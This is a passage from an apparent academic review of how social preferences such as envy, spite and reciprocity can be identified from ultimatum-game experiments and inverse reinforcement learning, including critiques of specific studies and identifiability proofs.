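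Fehr and Schmidt chose the four types to match existing ultimatum game results, then checked whether the same types could explain behaviour in four other games. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study to argue that experimental economists should be more careful about what they claim. They objected that ultimatum game data fit more than one distribution of weights, and that Fehr and Schmidt felt free to change the weights when they had new data to explain.

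In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed their distribution was the only one that fits. They had described their check as "rather crude", and were happy for critics to call the exercise a parameterization. They switched to two types because solving the contract games with four was very tedious, and they used the same two types in all three articles on contracts. They said they used the theory in those articles to interpret results, not to test it.

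Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the theory, citing a large body of experiments as evidence that people dislike inequality. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

The critics seem right that the data don't determine the weights. An ultimatum game doesn't show how α and β are related within a person, so Fehr and Schmidt had to assume it. Their reply still fairly defends the 1999 article's description of itself. The switch to two types did no obvious harm in the contract games, which they used to study why one kind of contract outperformed another. But an observer who used those two types to predict bargaining would expect people to accept $2 about twice as often as the students did.

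Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory, with the experiment's framing determining which norm applies. Fehr and Schmidt objected that this could explain any result after the fact unless there was a theory of which framing triggers which norm. Fehr and Schmidt's own formula makes testable predictions, some of which have failed.

### Larger weights in games than in simple choices

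The estimates depend heavily on the kind of task. In some studies, participants played games in which their earnings also depended on what someone else did, as in the ultimatum game. In others, they simply chose between ways of dividing money with a passive partner. In Nunnari and Pozzi's regression, the mean α is about 0.83 in games and 0.24 in simple choices. The corresponding thresholds for rejecting an offer are 31 and 16 percent.

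An observer who estimated people's envy from simple choices would therefore expect the average person to accept $2 out of $10. The estimate from games instead predicts a refusal. Its 31 percent threshold is close to the 33 percent average in the 2014 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues.

Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the difference as support for the view that α in games includes reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality. A passive partner has done nothing that people could resent. The menu experiments also support this view. But other causes may contribute to the difference. The two kinds of study had different participants, and the ultimatum game cannot register a negative α, which would raise the average in games even if no one cared about intentions.

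Guilt changes in the opposite direction, with a mean β of about 0.23 in games and 0.37 in simple choices. This may be because people feel worse about being ahead when they alone determine the outcome. Estimates did not differ detectably between students and other adults, or between online and in-person studies.

### Testing refusals without a formula

All of these estimates assume that the Fehr–Schmidt formula, or something close to it, is correct. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer asked instead whether any stable ranking of outcomes that met one mild condition could produce a person's refusals.

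Economists usually test consistency by looking for contradictions across choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and then C over A. This test can't find a contradiction in a responder's choices, because each offer appears only once and the alternative is always nothing. If the researchers had required people to prefer more money for both players, every refusal would have failed the test. Castillo and colleagues chose a condition between these two, which they call quasi-monotone preferences. A person with such preferences welcomes any change that gives both players more, as long as their own gain is at least as large as the other player's.

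Suppose a responder accepts $3 when the proposer gets $9. They must then accept $5 when the proposer gets $10, because they gain $2 more and the proposer gains only $1 more. They may still refuse $4 when the proposer gets $20. They must also accept any offer that gives them at least as much as the proposer, because they gain at least as much as the proposer does compared with both getting nothing.

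The experimenters gave 83 students at Georgetown University nine ultimatum games with 13 possible offers in each, and the students said in advance how they would answer all 117 offers. The games differed in the size of the pot and in how much it cost the proposer to give the responder a dollar, which ranged from 20 cents to $5. Charles Manski has argued that choices alone can't separate people's beliefs from the rules they use to decide, but a responder knows what each reply will pay, so the test needs no assumption about beliefs.

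The replies of 54 students (65 percent) were fully consistent with quasi-monotone preferences, and 90 percent of the students were inconsistent in no more than 5 percent of their decisions. But both figures include the 31 students (37 percent) who accepted every offer and so were automatically consistent. Among the 52 who refused at least one offer, 23 were fully consistent and 44 had five or fewer inconsistencies.

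The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the 117 offers were generous ones that almost everyone accepts, so even erratic responders would have few inconsistencies. Castillo and colleagues simulated people who answered each offer at random, using the real acceptance rates. The simulated people averaged about seven inconsistencies, or 6 percent of decisions, while the real students who refused at least one offer averaged just under four. The fully consistent refusers are better evidence, because almost all of the simulated people had at least one inconsistency.

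Most economists call a choice rational if it fits a stable ranking of outcomes. Refusing money can meet that standard, and for 23 of these students it did. An observer who counts every refusal as irrational adds the assumption that people should want only money. But meeting the standard doesn't show that a refusal reflects what someone values. A responder who always refused less than 30 percent of the total as a bargaining policy would also meet it, as would one who consistently misunderstood the game.

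### Where the straight-line formula fails

Castillo and colleagues also tested a stricter condition, convexity. It requires that if a person finds each of two outcomes at least as good as nothing, they find any mixture of the two at least as good as nothing. For example, someone who accepts $20 when the proposer gets $80 must accept $2 when the proposer gets $8, because the smaller split is a mixture of the larger one and nothing.

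All 52 students who refused anything violated convexity, 45 of them at least six times. The two-player Fehr–Schmidt formula satisfies convexity for any positive α and β, because a responder's threshold is always the same share of the total, so it doesn't exactly fit the replies of any of these 52 students. Six or more violations by one student are also hard to explain as mistakes.

Among students who refused any offers, the highest offer refused averaged $8.21, or 23 percent of the pot, when the pot was $36 and giving a dollar cost a dollar. When the pot was $60, it averaged $11.28, or 19 percent. Both are close to the 24 percent that the average envy weight predicts, though about half of the students refused nothing in these games.

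The agreement disappears when the cost of giving changes. In the game where each dollar for the responder cost the proposer 20 cents, refusers turned down offers of up to $8.53 on average, although accepting would have left the proposer with only about $10.30. The formula explains this only if α is above 4.8. In the game where each dollar cost $5, refusers turned down up to $4.76 on average, which would have left the proposer with about $36. An α just above 0.15 is enough to explain that.

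A few students with very high demands could pull these averages up. Still, largely the same people appear very envious in one game and only slightly envious in the other. They may have wanted a minimum number of dollars as well as a minimum share, or they may have judged an offer partly by how much being generous cost the proposer.

### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether weights learned from a person's choices in one game predict what that person does in another. They estimated α for each of 61 students from the smallest offer out of £20 that the student would accept. To estimate β, they asked each student to choose whether to keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or have both of them receive the same smaller sum.

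The envy weights (α) varied widely. Nine students would accept an offer of nothing, which implies an α of 0, while eight demanded half the money, which implies an α of 4.5 or more. The distribution of α did not differ significantly from the one Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, but the guilt weights (β) differed from theirs. As in the meta-analysis, α and β were uncorrelated.

The students also made offers in the ultimatum game, contributed to a shared fund and played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Each pound contributed to the fund paid each player 70 pence. In the dilemma, players earned £14 each if both cooperated and £10 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned £17 and left the other player with £7. The table compares the formula's predictions with the students' choices. The last column shows the overlap expected if the weights were unrelated to behaviour.

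| Prediction | Students it covers | Students who did this | Students in both groups | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β above 0.5: offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| β below 0.3: contribute nothing to the fund | 20 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| α below 0.52: cooperate when moving first | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| β below 0.3: defect after the other player cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 | 12 |

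In the first three rows, the formula predicts roughly the right number of people but is wrong about which people. A researcher who compared only totals, as one must when different people play each game, would count these predictions as successes. In the last row, the predicted total is far off, but the students with low guilt weights were somewhat more likely to defect than the rest. The third prediction also assumes that first movers know how much guilt other people feel, so mistaken beliefs could explain a failure there.

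Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula picks up different motives in different games and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. The envy weight, which is estimated from the offers a student refuses, predicted behavior especially poorly and was almost no help in predicting whether the student would cooperate. It was related to how much a student offered as a proposer, but that may only mean that students who demand a lot expect others to do the same.

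### Types of people, and how stable they are

In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt called for a simple description of the types of social preference in a population, estimated from data. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) attempted one in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, using 160 students in Zurich after excluding 14 whose choices were too erratic. Each student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and another person, and faced the same choices again three months later. In 39 of the 117 choices, the other person was passive. In the rest, the other person had first done something kind or unkind, such as giving up a division that would have been better for the student.

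The method sorts people into groups with similar weights, without the researchers saying in advance what the groups should be like. Three groups gave the clearest sorting:

- Roughly 40 percent of the students were strong altruists. They would pay about 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead, and 19 cents when behind.
- Another 50 percent or so were moderate altruists, for whom the figures were 15 and 7 cents.
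- About 10 percent were averse to being behind, and would pay to reduce the other person's income when they had less.

Bruhin and colleagues put the last group's willingness to pay at 78 cents per dollar removed. That figure appears to contain the same error as Nunnari and Pozzi's 87 cents. The meta-analysis lists this group's envy weight as 0.437, for which the formula gives about 30 cents.

Refusing $2 out of $10 means giving up $2 to take $8 from the proposer, so a responder would refuse only if willing to pay more than 25 cents for each dollar taken away. On these estimates, only the smallest group would refuse, unless resentment of the offer added a good deal to that willingness. Calvillo and Burgeno's students refused far more often than that. Bruhin and colleagues ran no ultimatum game, so the comparison is an extrapolation, but it shows the same gap between games and simple choices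 as the meta-analysis.

Resentment had little additional effect in these data. For all three groups, the weights for reciprocity were generally smaller than those for the distribution of money. On average, a student who was ahead would pay about 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind. Unkindness had an even smaller effect than kindness.

The finding that distribution matters more than reciprocity seems to conflict with the menu experiments, where the proposer's alternatives mattered a lot. This may be partly because the largest distributional weight in the Zurich data is for generosity towards someone who has less, which doesn't apply to a responder facing a low offer. In the first session, the average student, when behind, put a small positive weight of about 0.08 on the other person's payoff, whereas envy would make that weight negative.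 The finding therefore gives little reason to think that envy drives refusals.

An observer who fits one reward function to everybody can mistake some people's preferences for errors. With that small positive average weight for all, the model treats every costly reduction of the other person's income as a random error. Up to a fifth of the students made such choices at some prices, and the three-group model attributes most of them to a minority who consistently preferred to reduce the other person's income when they were behind.

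The groups were fairly stable, with 121 of the 160 students (76 percent) in the same group three months later. Group membership also helped to predict behaviour in a new game, where students decided whether to repay someone who had trusted them with money. Personal characteristics such as age, income and personality explained 6 percent of the variation in repayment, and adding predictions from the three groups raised this to 35 percent. Also using separate weights for each student raised it only to 37 percent.

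The group most likely to refuse low offers was also the least stable. Only 57 percent of the students in it at the second session had been in it at the first. Its estimated weights implied that its members would never repay trust except by mistake, but when repaying cost little, they often did, about as often as the moderate altruists.

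## When social terms can be recovered from choices

Every estimate of an envy weight so far has assumed a formula for the reward function. More replies to the same offers make the estimate more precise, but they can't distinguish that formula from another that predicts the same replies. To tell envy from spite, or either from resentment, an observer needs offers where the two motives lead to different replies.

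### What a set of offers can reveal

Suppose that the responder's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as their own money, the proposer's money and the gap between the two. If p is the chance of acceptance, the logit choice rule gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …).

Each w is the weight on a feature, and each d is that feature's value after acceptance minus its value after refusal. With enough replies to an offer, the observer knows the left-hand side. Each offer then gives one linear equation in the unknown products kw₁, kw₂ and so on.

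These equations have a single solution only if the feature differences are linearly independent across the offers, meaning that no weighted combination of them is zero at every offer unless all the weights are zero. If a combination with weights that are not all zero does equal zero at every offer, the observer can add any multiple of those weights to the inferred weights without changing any prediction. Even with independent features, the observer can recover only the products from the choices, and so must again fix a unit, such as a weight of one on the responder's own money.

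Adding offers doesn't necessarily help. Calvillo and Burgeno's students answered five different offers out of $10. But when the total is fixed and the responder gets half or less, any weighted sum of the features just listed is a straight line in x, the responder's share. Five acceptance rates can show that a straight line fits badly, but they can determine only two numbers, its slope and its break-even point, however many weights the formula has.

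The three derivations that follow are arithmetic on formulas introduced earlier, not experimental findings.

### Envy or spite

Recall that a Fehr–Schmidt responder who is behind weighs the two payoffs in the same proportion as someone with a fixed spite of λ = −α/(1 + α). If y is the proposer's share,

x − α(y − x) = (1 + α) × [x − (α/(1 + α)) × y].

The term in brackets is the spiteful person's score, and the factor in front only changes the precision. So an envious responder with precision k and a spiteful one with precision k(1 + α) are equally likely to accept any given offer below half. Nunnari and Pozzi's average envy weight of 0.467 corresponds to a λ of −0.318, and we cannot tell which description is right from offers below half, however many we observe.

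Offers above half can distinguish envy from spite, because an envious person has no reason to resent someone who has less. For these offers, the score in the Fehr–Schmidt model becomes (1 − β)x + βy, while the spiteful responder's formula stays the same. The two agree only if β equals −α, which would mean the person enjoys being ahead as much as they dislike being behind. At a k of 0.5, a responder with the average guilt weight (β = 0.331) refuses $9 out of $10 about 4 percent of the time. The spiteful responder, whose precision is higher by the factor 1 + α, refuses it about 0.2 percent of the time. In 200 replies, that is about eight refusals versus fewer than one.

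Many experiments can't detect refusals of generous offers because they ask only for the smallest offer a person would accept and assume the person would accept anything larger. In *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2007) asked 579 responders from a representative panel of Dutch adults whether they would accept each of eight splits of €10. More than 90 percent accepted offers close to half, but only a little over 55 percent accepted the whole €10. Spite would make people more willing to accept the whole amount, since that offer leaves the proposer with nothing. Guilt within Fehr and Schmidt's limits doesn't explain these refusals either, just as it couldn't explain those in Papua New Guinea.

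### A cost of accepting, or a dislike of the other's gain

In most experiments x + y is the same for every offer. Call this sum S. A responder with a weight λ on the proposer's payoff scores

x + λ(S − x) = (1 − λ) × [x − c], where c = −λS/(1 − λ).

The bracket now describes someone who doesn't care what the proposer gets but loses a flat amount of satisfaction, c, by accepting any offer, or gains the same amount by refusing. The flat $2.80 that fitted the students' choices is therefore equivalent to λ = −0.39 when the sum is $10.

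Changing the sum to be divided distinguishes a flat cost from spite. With $20, a responder with the flat cost still breaks even at $2.80, but a spiteful one breaks even at $5.60. Changing how much it costs the proposer to give a dollar also works if the observer sees at least two different costs. Castillo and colleagues varied both across their nine games.

This test doesn't rule out a third possibility. Accepting might carry a penalty of 28 percent of the total at stake, because people judge an insult by the size of the pot. Accepting would then score x − 0.28(x + y), or 0.72x − 0.28y, which predicts the same choices as spite with a λ of −0.39. Distinguishing this penalty from spite requires a game in which refusal doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. To tell spite from envy, people must also have a chance to hurt someone who has less than they do.

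The table shows what four responders would do. All four fit the students' low offers equally well. The envious one has no guilt. In the last column there is no offer, and the person has $10 and can pay $1 to destroy someone else's $4.

| What weighs against accepting | Accepts $2 of $10 | Accepts $4 of $20 | Accepts $2 when the proposer keeps $8 regardless | Pays $1 to destroy $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
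| Flat cost of $2.80 | 30% | 78% | 30% | 26% |
| Cost of 28% of the pot | 30% | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Envy, α = 0.64 | 30% | 16% | 82% | 39% |
| Spite, λ = −0.39 | 30% | 16% | 82% | 60% |

The four terms need different precisions (k) to produce the same replies in the first column: 1.05 for both costs of accepting, 0.46 for envy and 0.76 for spite. An observer who already knew the responder's k from choices about money alone could therefore use the $10 offers to tell some of them apart, provided that a stingy offer doesn't change k.

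The pots also need to differ a lot in size. If the observer compares pots of $10 and $11, the predicted acceptance rate for a $2 offer from the $11 pot is 30 percent under the flat cost and 24 percent under spite, so hundreds of replies are needed to tell them apart. If the larger pot is $20 instead, the predicted rates for a $4 offer are 78 and 16 percent, and a dozen replies would usually be enough.

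### Unkindness with a single menu

Suppose that the proposer can always offer any amount from $0 to $10, and that the responder believes the proposer expects acceptance. For offers below half, the advantage of accepting over refusing is

- x − 2α(5 − x) in the Fehr–Schmidt model,
- x − Y(10 − x)(5 − x) in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of reciprocity,
- x − 2r(10 − x)(5 − x) in Falk and Fischbacher's.

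The two reciprocity models are identical if Y equals 2r, even though they assign different levels of unkindness to the same offer when the menu changes. Both also match a Fehr–Schmidt responder whose envy weight is Y(10 − x)/2 rather than a constant. That weight rises from 2.5Y for an even split to 5Y for an offer of nothing.

When the menu never changes and the responder's beliefs are fixed, the offer determines both the final payoffs and how kind the proposer was, so the observer can rewrite any definition of kindness as a function of payoffs. Only the assumed shape of the formula then separates reciprocity from a distributional preference. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, let the shape vary and estimated that the dislike of being behind grows more slowly than the gap in payoffs, whereas the penalty in the two reciprocity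 formulas grows faster. The estimate therefore counts against these formulas as the only explanation, but a modeller could write another kindness formula that matches it.

With a second menu, the observer doesn't need to trust the curve, because changing the menu can change how kind an offer is without changing the payoffs. Any difference in replies must then come from something other than final payoffs, and the menu experiments found such differences. To calculate Y from the difference, the observer also needs to know k, which requires offers of more than one size.

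In a related 2007 experiment, Bellemare and colleagues randomly assigned responders either to an ordinary ultimatum game or to a version in which a computer picked one of the eight splits with equal probability. They modeled the envy weight as α for responders facing the computer, and as α plus an extra amount for perceived intentions for responders facing a human proposer. Choices in the computer group therefore identify α, and the difference between the groups identifies the extra amount.

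Only 5.2 percent of responders accepted every split from a human proposer, compared with 19.1 percent when the computer chose the split. Another 27.1 percent refused every human offer below €4.50 and accepted every offer above it, compared with 16.3 percent for the computer's offers. Bellemare and colleagues estimated that concern for distribution outweighed concern for intentions across the whole population, though intentions mattered more to young and educated people, particularly when offers were generous.

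No one played both versions, so the comparison is better evidence about averages than about why a particular person refused. The computer could also have picked a better split, and Güney and Newell's coin-flip results suggest that responders may mind missing one even when nobody is to blame. That disappointment could account for some of what is counted here as a distributional preference.

### Preferences mixed with beliefs

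A proposer's offer depends on what the proposer wants and on which offers they think the responder will accept. Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, drew attention to this problem, and Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with six kinds of proposer. Three care only about their own money. The other three value the product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness. Each holds one of three beliefs about how likely the responder is to accept an offer of c dollars. For a $10 pot, these are the best offers:

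| Believed chance of acceptance | Cares about own money | Values the product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| c/(10 − c), reaching 100% at $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| c/10, reaching 100% at $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer exactly half. The selfish proposer in the second row is plausible, because Calvillo and Burgeno's students accepted offers at roughly the rate this proposer expects. An observer who saw only the even split could not tell whether the proposer was generous or was selfish and knew how likely each offer was to be accepted.

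Economists usually deal with this by assuming that participants' beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out in its abstract that this means assuming participants already know what the researcher is trying to learn. Its proposed method drops the assumption, so it generally can't identify how common each type of person is, but it can narrow the range. Manski recommends asking people directly what probabilities they have in mind.

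This problem does not arise for responders who care only about payoffs, but a reciprocal responder also has to judge what the proposer meant. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, refusing $2 gave the responder a utility of 24Y if they thought the proposer expected acceptance and 40Y otherwise, where Y is the responder's sensitivity to unkindness. Refusing is therefore worth 2.4 both to a responder with a Y of 0.10 who thinks the proposer expected acceptance and to one with a Y of 0.06 who does not. They respond identically to the offer, although the first is much more sensitive to unkindness.

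To estimate Y, the observer needs the responder's beliefs about the proposer's beliefs, which Bellemare and colleagues consider difficult to elicit. In their 2007 experiment, they instead asked responders a simpler question: how many of 100 proposers would make each offer? Responders who thought low offers were rare refused them significantly more often. This fits the idea that an insult is worse when it is unexpected. However, responders gave these estimates after choosing their replies and may have adjusted the estimates to match their choices.

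Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked players about both kinds of belief in a small ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma played in turns. About 80 percent of first movers chose what would earn them the most given their beliefs, what the reciprocity model predicts, or both. When the same choice fits both, measuring beliefs doesn't reveal the motive, so the observer also needs situations in which self-interest and reciprocity would lead to different choices.

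### When a refusal changes later offers

In repeated bargaining, a reply can affect which offers come next. The observer then has to separate what a person gets from refusing now from what they expect to gain later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much remains open even when the observer knows precisely how often the person takes each action in each situation, or state. Choose any function v that gives each state a number. In the notation used here, the reward

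reward(s, a) = (1/k) × ln(probability of a in s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The discount factor γ says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, and v(s) turns out to be the total the person expects from state s onwards. Every choice of v gives a different explanation of the same behaviour.

Consider a responder who cares only about money, with a k of 1 and a γ of 0.5. Proposers offer $2 each round until the responder refuses once, then $5 every round after that. The responder's expected total is about 5.60 while offers are low and 10.01 after a refusal. Refusing therefore brings a future gain of 0.5 × (10.01 − 5.60), or about $2.20, compared with $2 for accepting, and the responder refuses the $2 about 55 percent of the time.

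An observer who set v to the same number in both states would see the person give up $2 more often than not and infer a dislike of accepting worth $2.20. This inferred reward explains the replies to the $2 offer exactly as well as the true one. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume v is the same in both states by treating the person as short-sighted. An observer who applied such a method to repeated bargaining would mistake a sensible policy for a taste for refusing.

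More data of the same kind can't help. With n states and m actions, there are n × m rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the behaviour gives only n × (m − 1) independent values, n fewer than needed.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can remove this freedom. If the observer sees people with the same reward act under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different rules for how actions lead to later states, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which changes no choices. In the example, the observer only needs to see the same responder when refusals are secret and can't change later offers. Someone who cares only about money would then accept $2 about 88 percent of the time, while someone with a $2.20 dislike of accepting would still accept only 45 percent.

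Fehr and Henrich's experiment varied whether proposers saw responders' records. However, the proof requires the reward to be the same in both environments. If a public record also makes a low offer feel more humiliating, choices in the two environments reflect different rewards.

### Why one equilibrium says little

When several people interact and all their rewards are unknown, each person's behaviour depends on the others' behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a stag hunt to show how inferring rewards can go wrong. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. The first row of the table shows the true game, and the other two show games that an observer might infer instead.

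| Game | Both hunt stag | One hunts stag, one hunts hare | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| First rival | 2 each | 0 each | −1 each |
| Second rival | 2 each | −1 for stag, 2 for hare | −10 each |

Suppose the observer always sees both players hunt stag. The observer can conclude only that neither player would gain by being the only one to switch to hare, which is true in all three games. But in the true game, both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium. In the first rival game it isn't, because hunting stag is better whatever the other player does. The second rival game has two equilibria that the true game lacks, in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

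An ultimatum game in which the proposer always offers half and the responder always accepts has the same problem. The responder evidently prefers half to nothing, but we can't tell whether they would accept $2. Random behaviour helps, because people then sometimes make choices that a perfectly reliable player never would. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone follows the logit choice rule given how the others play.

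With precisions of 0.5 and 1 in the true game, the first player hunts stag 78 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. Assume that the observer knows the precisions and knows that the game is symmetric. Let A be the payoff from hunting stag together, B from hunting hare while the other hunts stag, C from hunting stag alone, and D from hunting hare together. The logit rule gives two equations:

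- 0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5
- 0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = ln(0.89/0.11)

The solution is roughly A − B = 3 and D − C = 1. This rules out both rivals, but it doesn't determine the four payoffs, as Freihaut and Ramponi point out.

An observer would need the missing information to detect altruism or spite. If one player is hunting stag, the other's decision to join in changes the first player's payoff by A − C. In the true game this is 3, so joining in helps the first player. But payoffs of A = 3, B = 0, C = 5 and D = 6 give the same two differences and the same behaviour, and with them joining in lowers the first player's payoff by 2. An observer therefore can't tell from this behaviour alone whether a player's choice helps or harms the other.

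Games with random choice can also have more than one equilibrium, contrary to what Freihaut and Ramponi say. If both players in the true game have a precision of 4, there is one quantal response equilibrium in which each hunts stag about 3 percent of the time and another in which they almost always do. An observer can still infer the players' rewards from whichever equilibrium they are in, but knowing those rewards won't always be enough to predict how they will play.

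### Seeing the same people with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, recover the social term by watching people in more than one group. Their setting is a Markov game, in which everyone's actions together determine the next state. For two people, i and j, they assume that

reward of i = private reward of i + λᵢ × private reward of j.

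In larger groups, λ multiplies the average of the others' private rewards. The observer knows neither the private rewards nor λ.

Suppose there are five actions in each state. An observer who sees one pair gets four independent numbers per state from each person's behaviour, or eight in total, but must find ten private rewards per state. If three people play in all three possible pairs, the observer gets 24 numbers per state and must find 15 private rewards, because each person's private reward stays the same with both partners. The observer must also find each person's λ, but this adds only three unknowns for the whole game.

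Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem concerns groups of n people drawn from n + 1, with each person appearing in two groups. Three groups are enough for everyone to appear twice. If the groups are sufficiently different, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant.

A rank condition defines "sufficiently different". For one person and their two groups, the unknowns are the totals the person expects from each state onwards in each group, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. For each state and action, the observer forms an expression that subtracts the discounted expected total in the next state from the total in the current state, once for each group. These expressions form a matrix with 2|S| columns, and its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, must be 2|S| − 1. Then only constant changes to the expected totals can go unnoticed.

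If both groups of partners behave identically, the second half of the matrix repeats the first, and the rank is only |S|. The groups must behave differently enough that the person's own actions lead to different states with each group.

Turn-taking makes this condition hard to satisfy. After an offer is made in an ultimatum game, the next state depends only on the responder's reply, so changing the proposer has no effect in those states. Two proposers differ only in which offers they make, which raises the rank to at most |S| + 1. With more than two states, that rank is too low for the theorem to guarantee recovery. The earlier derivations could recover social terms from one-shot offers because they assumed that each person's private reward was their own money, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis assume almost nothing about private rewards.

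Their proof also has gaps. In the preprint of the same paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) consider three things that might hide a change in someone's λ: a change in that person's expected totals, in their private rewards, or in the other people's private rewards. They rule out each one separately and conclude that no combination of them could hide it, which doesn't follow. They also assume that the others' private rewards vary from state to state. If a partner's private reward were the same in every state, a spiteful person and a kind one would behave identically towards them, whatever the rank. Still, the observer has many more numbers than unknowns with five actions, and the simulations recover λ far more accurately with several groups, so the conclusion probably holds in most games of this kind.

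The theorem relies on several other assumptions:

- People know one another's private rewards.
- Each private reward depends only on the state and on that person's own action.
- The rules of the game treat all players alike.
- Behaviour is exactly a quantal response equilibrium, and the observer knows it without error.
- Everyone has the same precision k, which the observer also knows.
- A person's λ is the same towards every partner, whatever the partner has done.

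Assuming that both people have the same precision affects what λ means, because choices reveal each person's private rewards only after multiplication by that person's precision, k. If person i has twice the precision of person j, the observer will overestimate j's precision and underestimate j's rewards relative to i's, and so infer a λᵢ twice its true value. A mild spite of −0.3 would appear as −0.6. Without a common unit such as money, the observer can't tell whether i cares a great deal about j's payoff or j chooses less reliably.

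The last assumption excludes reciprocity. Someone might have a λ of 0.2 towards a partner who shares and −0.4 towards one who doesn't. The method needs partners who behave differently to find λ, but those differences change a reciprocal person's λ. If λ depended only on who the partner was, each of the three people would have two values instead of one. That adds only three unknowns to the earlier count, so an extended method might still recover them, though the theorem doesn't cover this case. If λ changes during play in response to how partners have acted, the observer also needs a rule for how past actions affect it. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on the history of play to future work.

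## Trials of inverse-reward methods on bargaining and shared tasks

Proofs about which rewards are identifiable assume that the observer knows exactly how often people take each action. In practice, a method has to estimate those rates from limited data and then search a very large set of possible rewards. Few researchers have tried this on bargaining. The most thorough trial of inferring altruism used simulated players whose motives the researchers had set.

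### Ultimatum games in four countries

People in different countries may bargain differently because they want different things, or because they expect others to behave differently. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012), in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to determine which explanation was right by learning a separate reward function for each country. They knew of no earlier use of inverse reinforcement learning on the ultimatum game.

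They started from Roth and colleagues' 1991 comparison of the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia, which gives the rates at which people made and accepted offers in the first and last rounds. For each country, they wrote a simulated proposer and a simulated responder that acted at those rates. Their game had five rounds, with $100 at stake in each. They interpolated the rates for the middle three rounds, so round 2 mostly followed the first-round rates and round 4 mostly followed the last-round rates. The two programs played each other, and the record of their play served as the "expert" data, the behaviour that a learned reward should reproduce.

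The reward was a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. Eleven features recorded whether the player's own gain in the round had reached $0, $10 and so on up to $100, and another eleven did the same for the other player. Five compared the two gains, for example whether the player had more than twice as much as the other. Six recorded whether the smaller gain was $0, $10 and so on up to $50. Each feature had a separate weight for each action the player could take. Further features recorded both players' total winnings so far.

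To find the weights, Nouri and colleagues used a procedure that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had published in 2004:

1. Let a player who acts at random play against the country's simulated partner.
2. Compare that player's record with the expert data and calculate weights from the differences.
3. Train a new player, by trial and error, to earn as much as possible under the reward those weights define.
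4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the newest player's record is close enough to the expert data.

They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. For a yes-or-no reply, a divergence of 0.10 is roughly the difference between accepting 80 percent of offers and accepting 63 percent. The table shows the divergence from the expert data for three kinds of trained responder.

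| Responders | Random weights | Own money only | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Israel | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Yugoslavia | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The learned reward came closest in every country, for proposers too. Among American proposers, the divergence was 2.84 for the learned reward, 3.95 for random weights and 19.82 for money alone. Money alone probably did so badly because a proposer who wants only money always makes the most profitable offer, while real proposers' offers vary.

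### Why a close fit does not reveal the weights

Nouri and colleagues conclude that cultures differ in their goals, not just in their conventions. To test this, they used the reward learned in one country to train a responder against another country's proposers. If goals differ, a reward learned in another country should fit worse than the local one.

| Responders | Local reward | Reward learned in Israel | Reward learned in the US |
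|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Japan | 0.11 | 0.11 | 14.94 |
| Israel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.62 |
| Yugoslavia | 0.06 | 0.12 | 7.51 |

The Israeli reward fitted responders almost as well as the local one everywhere, so these results give little reason to think that responders in the four countries wanted different things. The proposer results are better evidence of a difference between countries, since the local reward fitted best in all four. Nouri and colleagues suspect that some of their runs had not fully converged, which could explain some of the oddities in both sets of results.

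The first row matters more for inferring values from the weights. The American and Israeli rewards reproduce American replies equally well but lead to completely different behaviour when the proposers are Israeli. At most one of them can describe what American responders wanted, and we can't tell which from the American data.

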